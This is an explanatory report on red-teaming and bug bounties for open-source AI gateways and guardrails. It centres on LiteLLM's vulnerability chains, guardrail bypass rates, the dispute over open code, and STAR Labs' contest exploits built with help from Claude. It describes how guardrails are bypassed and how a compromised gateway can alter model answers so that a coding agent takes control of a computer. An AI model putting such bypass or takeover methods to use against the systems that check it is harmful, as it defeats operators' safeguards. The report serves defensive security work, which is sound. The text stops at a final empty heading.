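# Red-teaming and bug bounties for open-source AI gateways and guardrails

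## What AI gateways and guardrails do, and how they fail

An AI gateway is a server that sits between an organisation's applications and the companies that supply language models. The applications send requests to the gateway, which forwards each one to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another provider under the organisation's account. The gateway also controls who may use which model, caps spending and keeps logs. A guardrail is a component that inspects prompts, model outputs or the calls a model makes to outside tools, and blocks or alters those it classifies as unsafe. Guardrails often run inside the gateway because all the traffic already passes through it.

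Much of this software is open source, so anyone can read the code and look for flaws. Maintainers can also invite people to do so through red-teaming and bug bounties. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Both bring in people beyond the developer's staff and chosen auditors. Much of the evidence on whether this uncovers serious flaws earlier comes from LiteLLM, an open-source gateway with an unusually full public security record in 2026.

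### The software in current use

LiteLLM, developed by the company BerriAI, gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. A programmer can use it as a Python library inside one application. BerriAI recommends the gateway, a server that an organisation hosts itself, for serving several applications or many users.

Python programmers install the package from a public index called PyPI. Pepy.tech's *litellm* page showed 96,969,554 downloads from the index in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine gave "almost 100,000 downloads a month" in October, probably a slip for 100 million. The index figure includes downloads by automated build systems, which may fetch the same package many times a day, and by programmers who use the library but never run the gateway. It is therefore better evidence of how much other software relies on LiteLLM than of how many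 organisations run it. The programmer Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relayed a count of 2,337 packages that depended on it in March.

Other gateways have public code as well. IBM's *MCP Gateway*, also called ContextForge, puts many tool servers and ordinary web services behind one address.

Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails are toolkits for assembling checks around a model. LLM Guard comes with ready-made scanners, which Help Net Security's *LLM Guard* lists as including checks for harmful language, data leaks and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model depart from its instructions. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails* describes a newer project of that name, which uses a single language model to detect both unsafe content and attempts at manipulation across 119 languages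 and dialects. LiteLLM can call several of these products from inside the gateway, but its built-in connections to LLM Guard and Llama Guard require a commercial licence.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a customer's complaint. The assistant's request carries a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issues and only the gateway accepts. The assistant never holds the provider's real key.

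The gateway first looks up the virtual key. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, it checks a fast cache, then the database if the key isn't there, and confirms that the key is valid and within budget. It then applies limits on requests and tokens per minute (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure usage) for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. In a deployment that Intel documents, a request with an invalid key gets an error and goes no further.

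The key also determines access rights. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, the models a key can reach depend mainly on the key's own record, while its access to administrative functions depends on its owner's role. Unless someone has restricted it to a list of permitted functions, an administrator's key can therefore create other keys and change users' accounts, even if the administrator made it only to run a chatbot. The master key ranks above all virtual keys and has full administrative rights.

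Next comes the guardrail. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* gives the operator a choice of when it runs:

- before the call to the model, on the prompt;
- during the call, on the prompt, with the answer held back until the check finishes;
- after the call, on the prompt and the answer;
- on the logged text afterwards, where it records a verdict and blocks nothing.

A check that runs during the call saves time, but it cannot keep the customer's details inside the organisation because the prompt is already on its way to the provider. It can still withhold the answer from the employee. A guardrail that runs before the call can keep those details inside by refusing the request or by masking the sensitive part, such as a card number, and sending the rest.

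The router then picks a destination. An organisation may have several deployments of the same model, and the router spreads the load among them, retries on another if one fails, and moves to a different model if the whole group fails. The gateway translates the request into the provider's format, attaches the provider's key and sends it. It then returns the answer in a common format and writes the log in the background. The log records the cost, tokens, model and key. It leaves out the text of the prompt and the answer unless the operator opts in, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*.

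### What the gateway stores

All of this requires a database. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* lists organisations, teams, users, virtual keys, budgets, model settings and a row for each request. According to a LiteLLM security FAQ, the software encrypts the providers' keys and other credentials but keeps logs in plain text, along with any prompts and answers that it caches for reuse.

The encryption depends on one secret, the salt key. If the operator never sets it, the software uses the master key instead, so the same key gives administrative access to the gateway and decrypts every credential in the database.

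A gateway reduces what an intruder can steal from any one application, because the application holds a virtual key with a budget and a short list of models instead of real provider keys. However, the real keys are now stored together in the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an intruder can reach after taking over the server: the master key, the salt key and the database password; the key for every provider the organisation uses; the credentials for outside tools; and the conversations. Leaving prompts out of the log protects them only partly, because an intruder who controls the server can read new ones as they pass through.

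An intruder who compromises a gateway can also change the model's answers. Obsidian's researchers altered the answers sent to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gained control of the programmer's computer, because the agent takes actions there according to what the model returns. The damage can therefore extend beyond the accounts whose keys the gateway holds to any computer where an agent acts on answers the gateway relays.

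### Outside tools and the Model Context Protocol

Gateways increasingly connect agents to tools as well as models, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents query databases, start workflows and fetch live data. MCP first appeared in November 2024 and received its largest revision on 28 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools for a client to call. LiteLLM's *MCP Overview* describes a setup in which agents reach every tool through the gateway, which applies permissions by key, team and organisation. LiteLLM's *MCP Server Usage* includes setup guides for Slack, Atlassian and Linear, so an intruder in the gateway can potentially reach credentials that give access to a company's messages, documents and project records.

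MCP also adds ways to run commands. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification defines two standard ways for a client and a server to communicate. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends web requests to a server that is already running. With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text. This is normal on a programmer's laptop, where the person who picks the command owns the machine. When a gateway is the client, however, the command comes from a configuration entry and runs on the host that holds everyone's keys, so anyone who can register a stdio server can start a program on that host.

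LiteLLM restricted this to administrators and to a list of approved commands. Obsidian's researchers, using administrator rights, still obtained full command access that way, which they classed as a design trade-off rather than a bug. Any flaw that gave an attacker administrator rights therefore also gave them control of the whole machine.

According to LiteLLM's *Release Notes*, the maintainers have since turned stdio servers off by default, starting with version 1.104.0 of 3 October 2026. To turn them on, an operator must set a flag in the server process's environment; the same setting in the configuration file or the database has no effect. Administrator rights in the web interface should therefore no longer be enough to open this route. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification* instead requires stdio servers to run in containers, which separate them from one another.

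### Three kinds of failure

A gateway or guardrail can fail because of a defect in its code, a check that misses something, or the way someone installed it. Any of the three can leak the same customer record, but they need very different fixes.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found that LiteLLM failed to check users' permissions before changing its own configuration while running. Anyone with an account could exploit this vulnerability and could potentially take over the server completely. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Check Point notified the developers privately and that version 1.83.9 contains the fix.

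The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-35029. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability, so researchers, maintainers and operators can be sure they mean the same one. A CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. Obsidian's researchers gave 9.9 to a chain of three LiteLLM flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the server. An advisory is the maintainer's public notice of a flaw, the versions affected and the fix. None of these terms implies that anyone has been harmed. An incident is an event in which someone uses a flaw against a real system without permission. LiteLLM had one in March 2026, when two compromised releases were on PyPI for 46 minutes and were downloaded 46,996 times, according to the count Willison relayed.

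This kind of vulnerability usually has a definite fix because the rule is clear. An ordinary user must not be able to change the server's configuration, and a tester can check whether the new version prevents it. Finding every place where the rule applies may take longer. One of the flaws in Obsidian's chain appeared in several functions that create or change keys, and fixing it took three separate code changes.

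Guardrail bypasses are harder to fix completely. A bypass is an input or output that a guardrail should have blocked but let through. Many guardrails give each piece of text a confidence score and act only above a threshold. In a sample configuration in LiteLLM's documentation, the guardrail masks card numbers only when the detector's confidence is at least 0.8. If an employee pastes in a real card number and the detector scores it at 0.7, the number goes to the provider unmasked, even though the code worked as intended. Lowering the threshold would catch that number, but it would also mask more order numbers and telephone numbers that look similar.

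Such a guardrail's performance is therefore measured by two rates: the share of unsafe text it misses and the share of harmless text it blocks. Moving a given detector's threshold lowers one rate and tends to raise the other. Thomas Wang, the chief executive of OpenGuardrails, told Help Net Security that one customer, a counselling service for young people, needs extremely high sensitivity to mentions of self-harm, while a complaints desk wants only the most severe insults flagged. A miss rate acceptable to the complaints desk could be dangerous for the counselling service.

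A low miss rate also offers less protection than it appears to against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a guardrail that stops 99% of attempts, *p* = 0.01, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the actual chance is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal and lower if they repeat the same failed idea. The developers of OpenGuardrails acknowledge that targeted attacks can still get past their model.

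Some bypasses work because the guardrail never examined part of the text, and these have a definite fix. LiteLLM closed one such gap in version 1.103.0, when its guardrails began scanning the system prompt (the standing instructions that an application sends along with the user's words) in requests that use Anthropic's format. The change also caused new false alarms, because some applications send long system prompts that a strict filter can block even when the user's own words are harmless. LiteLLM provides a setting to skip system prompts again.

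An unsafe installation can expose an organisation even when the software has no known vulnerabilities. An operator might put a gateway on the public internet with a default key still in place, or use the same key as both the master key and the salt key. LiteLLM's *MCP Deployment Guide* recommends a separate deployment or a firewall for operators who open their tools to outside clients, since the same server may otherwise expose its model functions too. It also notes that the gateway treats each tool server as available on the public internet unless the operator changes the setting.

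Maintainers share some responsibility because they choose the defaults. The change to stdio servers shows that they can make a risky option harder to turn on by accident, but they cannot reconfigure or upgrade a server that someone else runs. In the three months to mid-November 2026, pepy.tech counted 11.5 million downloads of LiteLLM 1.83.0 and 7.4 million of 1.82.6, both older than the release that fixed the flaw Check Point reported. Many of those downloads will have gone to build systems or to programs that use only the library, so the number of exposed gateways is smaller and cannot be determined from download counts.

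## Choosing what to publish for outside testers

A maintainer who wants outsiders to find flaws can publish any combination of the project's source code, a guardrail's model weights, the guardrail's rules and thresholds, a test server for people to attack, and notices of past flaws. Anything the maintainer publishes will also reach people who want to break into gateways.

### The parts a project can publish

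With the source code, a tester can follow a request through the gateway and look for a function that skips a permission check. The tester can also run a private copy with fictional customers and attack it without endangering anyone. An attacker can do the same and keep any flaws they find secret. But it is hard to withhold the code of software that customers install themselves. LiteLLM, for example, ships as a Python package of mostly readable source files, so everyone who installs it receives the code.

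Meta lets people download Llama Guard's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run the guardrail on their own computers. A tester can then feed it thousands of examples and measure its misses and false alarms at every threshold. The tester can also trace which parts of a text raised or lowered the score. Testers can't do either with a service that returns only "allowed" or "blocked".

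Having the weights mainly gives an attacker privacy. Someone who keeps trying can get past even a guardrail that stops nearly every attempt, but on a live service the failures show up in the logs and the operator may close the account. With a copy of the weights, the attacker can test attempts privately and send only the one that worked. That attempt will probably work against every gateway that runs the same model with the same settings. The maintainer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

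Testers need a guardrail's rules, because nobody can report a bypass without knowing what the guardrail should block. They have less need for the exact thresholds, which help an attacker keep a text just under the limit. In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), the Government Digital Service, which sets technology standards for the UK government, recommends open code but assumes that public repositories omit thresholds that would make a system materially easier to exploit. A guardrail project can follow this by publishing its categories and default settings while each operator keeps its own settings private, but operators who never change the defaults gain no secrecy.

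A hosted test service is a copy of the gateway or guardrail that the maintainer runs for people to attack. Testers don't have to install anything, and they can attack a guardrail whose code and weights stay private. However, they see only what the service returns, so they may miss a flaw that would be obvious in the code. Attackers can also practise on the service, but the maintainer can record their attempts, slow them down or shut the service down. The server should hold no customer data, and its provider keys should have a very low spending cap, because strangers are invited to try to steal what it stores.

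Testers can use past advisories to decide where to look next. Someone who reads about a missing check in one function can look for the same mistake in nearby functions and test whether the fix was complete. One of the LiteLLM flaws that Obsidian's researchers reported appeared in several functions. Attackers can also use an advisory to target servers that nobody has upgraded, but an open-source project gains little by withholding it. The fix is already visible in the code, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it. Without an advisory, most operators would never learn that they needed to upgrade.

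### Who may test

Publishing code and inviting testers are separate decisions. An open-source licence lets people read the code and attack their own copies. It doesn't permit them to attack anyone else's server, and it doesn't commit the maintainer to paying for a report or answering it. A maintainer can invite everyone or only a few people to test, whether or not the code is public.

| | Open to anyone | Testers chosen by the project |
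|---|---|---|
| **Public code** | Mozilla has paid outsiders for flaws in its Firefox browser since 2004. | The security company Trail of Bits carried out a commissioned audit of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, in 2022. |
| **Private code** | Apple opened its bounty to all researchers in December 2019. | Apple's bounty began in 2016 for researchers it had invited. |

In 2019, more people could expect payment for attacking the iPhone, though Apple still kept most of its code private. A project can also combine approaches. For example, curl already had a public bounty when Trail of Bits examined it.

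Different kinds of testers look for different flaws. A hired auditor works through an agreed list, including parts of the code that no volunteer would choose to read. People who answer an open invitation pick their own targets, so they bring a wider range of ideas but may all test the same few functions. Testers without the code can only study the product's behaviour, which works better for testing a guardrail than for testing a gateway's permission checks.

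### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can both read public code, so their advantages might cancel out. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that they do under certain conditions.

He began with what engineers already knew about ordinary software failures. Testers find common bugs early and rare ones late. Suppose that bug *i* causes a failure in a fraction *Eᵢ* of random tests. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is about exp(−*Eᵢt*), which falls quickly for a common bug and slowly for a rare one. The bug's expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore *Eᵢ* × exp(−*Eᵢt*). After long testing, common bugs contribute almost nothing because someone has removed them, and extremely rare bugs contribute little because they hardly ever occur. In a large program with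 bugs of every degree of rarity, the contributions add up to roughly

*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate. If *K* is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once in the next 10,000 hours. For security, a failure means that someone has found a way in.

Suppose publishing the code makes everyone who looks for bugs λ times faster. The defenders' *t* hours now do the work of λ*t* hours, which cuts the failure rate per unit of work to *K*/(λ*t*). But the attacker also does λ units of work per hour, so the attacker succeeds at an hourly rate of λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*, the same rate as if the code had stayed private.

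Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, defenders with the code remove as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 50,000 hours without it. An attacker would then need about 50,000 hours to find a way in without the code, or about 10,000 with it.

A maintainer who publishes the code still has to fix many more bugs to end up equally secure. Anderson thought that avoiding this extra work might sometimes be a good reason to keep code closed.

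Anderson's proof requires many independent bugs that people find at random and fix immediately, so he did not claim that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice. He wanted to draw attention to the places where these conditions fail, and gateways and guardrails have several.

Slow patching probably matters most. Anderson cited a study of IBM mainframes which found that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and he noted that customers may have good reason to delay an update that could break something. If an operator never upgrades a gateway, the defenders' extra speed doesn't protect that server, but the attacker's extra speed still helps the attacker. The λ no longer cancels, and the attacker succeeds λ times as often. Anderson also reported a disturbing argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that if flaws are truly independent, fixing one barely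 makes the updated software harder to attack, but announcing it makes every server without the update trivial to attack.

In autumn 2026, for example, researchers used OpenAI's technology to find a critical flaw in the web programming language PHP, and OpenAI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre before the public announcement. LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reported that the internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of hacking attempts within two hours of the announcement. Thirty-two UK government services were offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied updates. Defenders had prepared a fix, but they still had to install it on every server before attackers arrived.

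Attackers also have an advantage when a system has very many bugs that are each hard to find, because they need only one. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who works for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular bug first. Publishing the code of such a system would favour the attacker. With λ at 5, the attacker needs 200 hours, while the defender still removes only about 0.5% of the bugs in a million hours.

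Real bugs are often related, which can help both attackers and defenders. In late 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Defenders can use the same connections to remove related flaws together. If a maintainer replaces scattered permission checks in a gateway with one shared check, this may prevent dozens of flaws that testers would otherwise report.

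People also don't test at random. Anderson observed that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. He also thought hostile testers are much more effective than evaluators paid by the vendor. Both points favour inviting more testers, whether or not the code is public. But protection depends on how much scrutiny the code actually gets. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, so a dull component may get far less attention from them than from a well-funded attacker.

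The model fits guardrail bypasses poorly because Anderson assumed that a bug is gone once it is found. After a maintainer retrains a guardrail on one successful bypass, a slightly different wording may still work, or the guardrail may raise new false alarms. More testing doesn't reliably lower the failure rate in proportion, so the balance in Anderson's proof is less useful for deciding whether to publish a guardrail's weights.

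### The dispute over AI tools that read code

AI tools that can find vulnerabilities by reading code raise λ for anyone with both the tool and the code. In April and May 2026, two organisations decided that such tools would help attackers more than the organisations themselves.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, had published its code for five years. On 14 April, its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet (2026) announced in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that the company would stop for security reasons. According to It's FOSS, he argued that exploiting an application used to take real expertise and that AI had changed this.

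Cal.com left an open version, Cal.diy, under a licence that allows almost any use. Pumfleet said that the company's production code had by then diverged significantly from it, with major rewrites of the login and data-handling systems, according to FOSS Force (2026). In the notes to *Cal.diy*, the maintainers strictly recommend it for personal, non-production use. Outsiders can still read some of the code, but not the current versions of the parts that protect customers' accounts. Anderson had hoped for studies of a program that split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com now has both, but they differ so much in code and use that comparing their flaws would reveal little about the effect of openness.

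A gateway's maintainer would gain less by following Cal.com's example. Cal.com's customers can use the product on Cal.com's servers without receiving the code, whereas organisations that host a gateway themselves need a copy of it in some form.

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, went further. On 29 April it told its technical staff to make all source code repositories private by default from 11 May, and teams that wanted an exemption had until 6 May to declare it. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reports that the instruction cited the risk that public repositories could disclose designs and configuration details to AI models that can take in and reason about code at scale, such as Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while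 NHS England assessed the effect of these models. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, called it a sensible temporary step but expected a published threat assessment to follow.

The warning behind the decision seems to have been about software the NHS uses but didn't write. According to a report in the trade publication HSJ, relayed by Patient Safety Learning, researchers with access to Mythos had told NHS England that the model could expose vulnerabilities in open-source software used across the NHS. Hiding the NHS's own repositories would leave that software public, and would at most conceal which components the NHS uses and how it connects them. One of the researchers said the restriction "will not improve security".

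The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for publicly funded code to be open, objected on 4 May. Its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argued that attackers could still examine the running systems and any existing copies of the code, but independent experts would lose the chance to report problems.

The GDS published guidance on 14 May, without naming NHS England. It accepted that source code gives attackers some advantage by reducing their uncertainty and speeding up their analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it judged that the advantage is usually small compared with the effect of whether a system has weaknesses at all and how quickly its owners can fix them. Attackers can probe a running service without the code, and defenders can use the same AI tools on their own software. The GDS also warned that keeping a repository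 private can make fixes seem less urgent, and that private code tends to drift until reopening it becomes expensive.

Its advice is to keep code open by default and to close it only for a specific reason. A team that wants an exception should write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm could realistically follow, and should seek approval again periodically. Before publishing, a team needs:

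- a named owner and a maintenance plan;
- a monitored address for vulnerability reports, with a process for triage;
- automatic scanning for vulnerabilities and for passwords or keys left in the code;
- deadlines for fixing serious flaws, and evidence that it meets them.

A team that can't manage this should find the staff or retire the system, since making the code private would leave the weaknesses in place. A gateway project could use the same list before it invites testers. In Anderson's model, openness helps attackers and defenders equally only if someone fixes each bug promptly, and otherwise it helps attackers more. The GDS was asking teams to meet that condition.

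The GDS called the advantage small but gave no figure for how much faster an attacker works with the code than without it. The tests it cited, by the UK's AI Security Institute, show how capable the models have become. According to Kimmich and John (2026), whose brief *Open by Default After AI* sides firmly with the GDS, NHS England published no threat assessment with its decision. Both positions therefore rest on judgements about λ and about whether the defenders can keep up.

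Kimmich and John add that closing code in response to one restricted model gains very little time. In July the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed as well on cyber tasks as leading commercial models released four months earlier. This weakens the case for closing code temporarily, because similar tools will soon be available without access restrictions. But it also means that many more attackers will have tools that work faster with the source code, which is an argument for keeping new code private. The finding therefore supports faster fixes more clearly than it supports either publishing code or withholding it.

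In mid-May, estimates of the number of repositories NHS England had closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, an FSFE article of 23 November, Näder (2026) found no sign that NHS England had changed course. At least 152 repositories in four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, and about a third of the organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories include code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Näder's count does not establish why each repository disappeared, so it may include projects that closed for other reasons.

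Much of the older code remains available elsewhere. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) described one volunteer's archive of repositories that UK government bodies had withdrawn, most of it web code, data analysis and other unremarkable material. As the live systems change, these copies will become less useful to attackers and to outside testers, who can no longer see whether a flaw they find in an old copy is still present in the software the NHS runs.

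## Testing the gateway's code and its installations

A tester can check a gateway's code for defects that let people break its rules, or check a running server for weak keys and risky settings. Both are necessary, because even flawless code won't protect a server that uses a master key printed in the manual.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Before testing the code, the tester has to decide whether the attacker is someone with no account, an ordinary user or an administrator. The tester also has to choose the gateway's settings, because some flaws matter only under unusual ones. For example, LiteLLM's notice about the flaws fixed in version 1.83.0 lists one as critical because it let people in without a valid login, but it affected only servers where the operator had turned on a login method that is off by default. For operators who kept the default settings, the greater risk came from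 two lower-rated flaws that an attacker with a valid key could exploit.

The tester then lists what each role should be unable to do. For LiteLLM's main roles, the list might begin like this:

| Role | Normal work | What it should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only user** | View records | Change any setting |
| **Ordinary user** | Call models and manage their own keys | Give a key more rights than they have, change their own role, or read a provider's key |
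| **Team or organisation administrator** | Manage members | Act outside the team or organisation, or obtain the credentials of someone with more power |
| **Server administrator** | Manage the whole gateway | Whatever the maintainer decides to reserve for the people who run the host machine |

The powers of server administrators are the hardest to classify as features or flaws. LiteLLM has let administrators start programs on the host, and Obsidian Security advises operators to treat administrator rights as access to the machine. Administrators can also make the gateway forward requests to any address, including the internal one where a cloud server collects its own credentials. The cloud-security company Wiz considered this intended behavior where administrators are trusted, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Unless the maintainer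 settles in advance what counts as a flaw, testers will report intended features and may ignore flaws they assume are intended.

Some failures are easy to catch once the list exists. CVE-2026-35029, a missing permission check, let any account change LiteLLM's configuration, even a read-only one, as Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes. A tester who tried every administrative function from every lesser role would have found it without reading any code. Check Point recommends that operators also confirm that users with limited roles can't do more than those roles allow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*.

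### Following data through the code

Testers can find other flaws only by tracing what happens to user-supplied text. The text is dangerous where it reaches a key, a setting or a command.

For example, a gateway attaches a provider's key to each request it sends, so a user who can choose the destination address may be able to collect the key. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a LiteLLM vulnerability of this kind, CVE-2026-59823, that any user of the gateway could exploit. The thief could then run up charges on the organisation's account without breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic.

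Testers can also trace in the opposite direction, from each secret to the places where it could leak. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported that its gateway could log users' credentials in plain text when a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of just its verdict. Administrators could then read the credentials in the web interface, as could anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring system. A tester who looked only for routes an attacker could take would have missed this leak, because it required no attack.

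Many programs have pairs of functions that do nearly the same job, and comparing their permission checks can reveal flaws. In LiteLLM, one function saved the details of a new tool server and another tested the connection to it. Both could start a program on the host. According to an advisory reproduced by DepScope, only administrators could save the details, but anyone with a valid key could test the connection and so run commands on the machine.

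LiteLLM lets administrators write a custom guardrail as a short program, which the gateway runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine. Wiz found that the function for installing a guardrail lacked protections that the function for trying one out had. Obsidian's researchers had reported what appears to be the same gap. The trial function's protections were also flawed, and the security company X41 D-Sec was able to escape them.

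### Running the test and recording the result

The tester should test each suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the gateway, installed as a customer would install it. The copy needs easily recognisable fake provider keys and an account for each role. It should be able to connect only to a second machine that the tester controls and that records everything it receives. If a fake key reaches that machine, the tester has proved, without exposing a real key, that the gateway leaks keys.

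A refused request doesn't always mean that a permission check worked. The request may have been malformed, or the function may have been broken. The tester can check by repeating the request from an administrator's account, where it should succeed. Testing immediately after changing an account's rights can also mislead, because LiteLLM keeps users' records in memory for 60 seconds and may still apply the old rights.

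Once an attack works, the tester repeats it on a fresh copy and goes no further than a harmless proof, such as reading a file planted for the purpose. The tester should record the exact release, the settings, the starting role, the functions involved and the consequence. These details let a maintainer reproduce the flaw and an operator tell whether it affects a particular server.

After the maintainer produces a fix, the tester repeats the original attack, tries the functions most similar to the one that failed, and checks that normal work still succeeds, because security changes can break things. In August 2026, a LiteLLM developer changed one line to hide credentials in the gateway's records of failed requests. Under an unusual combination of faults, the change made those records roughly double in size with every retry. At one customer, a single process grew to 61 GB of memory and the servers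 crashed dozens of times.

### How small defects combine

In the later affected versions of LiteLLM, no single vulnerability in Obsidian's chain of three was enough to give an ordinary user control of the server.

The first, CVE-2026-47101, was a missing check on the permissions that users gave their own keys. LiteLLM let users attach a list of permitted functions to a key, which was supposed to limit what the key could do. Because of a flaw in how the gateway read the list, the list could also give the key more access than its owner's role allowed. The key could then reach administrative functions, but many of them made a further check.

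The function for editing a user's account was an exception. It checked that people were editing their own account but not what they were changing, so they could make themselves administrators (CVE-2026-47102). An ordinary user couldn't normally reach the function, but an organisation's administrator could.

The last flaw in the chain was CVE-2026-40217, the escape from the guardrail sandbox, which let an administrator run any program on the server. A maintainer looking at it alone might have given it a low priority, because administrators already had extensive privileges. But the full chain, which Obsidian rated 9.9, let an ordinary user run any program on the server.

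According to Obsidian, the flaws arose because each part of the software relied on an earlier part to check the user's rights. Obsidian recommends that every sensitive function make its own check. LiteLLM did this for the guardrail functions in version 1.82.0. Before that version, an attacker could go straight from the first flaw to the last. Afterwards, the attacker also had to become an administrator, but the attack still worked until LiteLLM fixed the other two flaws.

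For each defect, then, a tester should note what an attacker gains from it, such as a new function, a higher role or a secret, and look for another defect that can be exploited from there. Wiz found two defects in LiteLLM that couldn't be combined in this way. One let people without an account use LiteLLM's tool connections, but only for tools that an organisation had opened to everyone. That didn't give them the administrator role they needed to exploit the other, the guardrail flaw that ran programs on the server.

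### STAR Labs' race against the fixes

In spring 2026 the security research company STAR Labs prepared to attack LiteLLM at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* describes how its researchers built working exploit chains against four successive releases, each giving them control of the server. They repeatedly had to start again because LiteLLM's developers kept closing the paths the chains used.

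| Release | Attacker's starting position | Defects combined | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.82.3** | No account | Error handling that granted administrator rights when the database failed; unsafe execution of administrators' code | The organisers excluded a setting that the attack needed |
| **1.83.7** | Ordinary user | Missing and overly loose checks on a key's permissions; users able to change their own role | LiteLLM protected the role |
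| **1.83.10** | Ordinary user | The same permission flaws; an invitation system that could hand over an administrator's key | LiteLLM rebuilt part of the invitation system |
| **1.83.14** | Ordinary user | A saved setting that could expose the master key | LiteLLM changed the code to reject such settings |

The starting position matters because attackers could spend months finding real flaws that the organisers' rules exclude. STAR Labs had several attacks that needed no account, but they relied on settings that operators have to turn on. The organisers allowed only the default configuration and gave each attacker an ordinary user's key instead.

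The attack on 1.83.14 worked because an earlier fix was incomplete. LiteLLM's configuration can refer to a secret by name, and the gateway fills in the value when needed. About two weeks earlier, the developers had stopped users from putting such references in a request, but users could still save one with a key, and the gateway would fill in the secret later. STAR Labs argues that the software should have rejected the reference when the user saved it, because the code that fills in secrets was scattered over many places.

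The same thing had happened with key permissions. LiteLLM had added a check to one way of setting them, and STAR Labs found another way that skipped it. This gap remained from version 1.83.7 to 1.83.14. Obsidian correctly tells operators that 1.83.14 fixes the three-flaw chain it found, but STAR Labs could still take over that release by a different path. A successful retest shows that one attack no longer works, but the tester still has to look for similar ones. In version 1.84.0, LiteLLM added further checks to the functions that update and regenerate keys.

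Fast releases shortened the time these attacks worked. By STAR Labs' dates, the chain for 1.83.7 worked for nine days, until 1.83.10 came out, and the next one worked for four. Obsidian dates 1.83.10 and 1.83.14 about a week earlier and three days apart. The researchers had kept their findings for the contest, so LiteLLM must have closed these paths through its own work and other people's reports. STAR Labs suggests that releases came quickly because LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system after the March incident, its developers seemed to be strengthening the software before the contest, and other researchers were reporting flaws in the same weeks.

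But a fix in the public code doesn't always reach the next release. The contest used a patched build of 1.83.14, released on 8 May, that didn't contain the fix for the last attack. STAR Labs later found that its attack still worked on that build after a small change. LiteLLM's developers had a similar lapse in September, when they fixed the memory problem in the code but two days later declared a version stable that didn't include the fix. The retest should therefore use the package that customers will download, even if the developers have already tested the corrected code.

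### What AI assistants contributed

STAR Labs used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The researchers asked it to look for ways around the login, and one of its findings was the faulty error handling in 1.82.3. They then asked for a way to make the database fail, and it found one within minutes. Later, while using the model to examine one of LiteLLM's fixes, they discovered the gap in the permission checks that they used in two chains.

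The model also summarised unfamiliar code, listed the gateway's functions and traced users' data towards dangerous parts of the code. These tasks make up most of the reading that the procedure above requires. Comparing similar functions also takes much less work with a model, because a tester can ask for every place that writes the same setting and then check each one.

According to STAR Labs, people still had to work out the chains and confirm that each attack worked. They started with the rights the contest allowed, identified what the attacker lacked, and looked for a defect that would supply it.

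This is one team's account of its own work, with no comparison group doing the same job unaided. It doesn't count the model's false leads, so it can't show how much time the assistant saved overall. The division of labour may also change, because Anthropic has since released more capable models. Wiz also used Claude Code to work through LiteLLM's code. Expert Insights credits the tool with finding flaws but doesn't explain how much of the work Wiz's staff did themselves.

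### Testing installations

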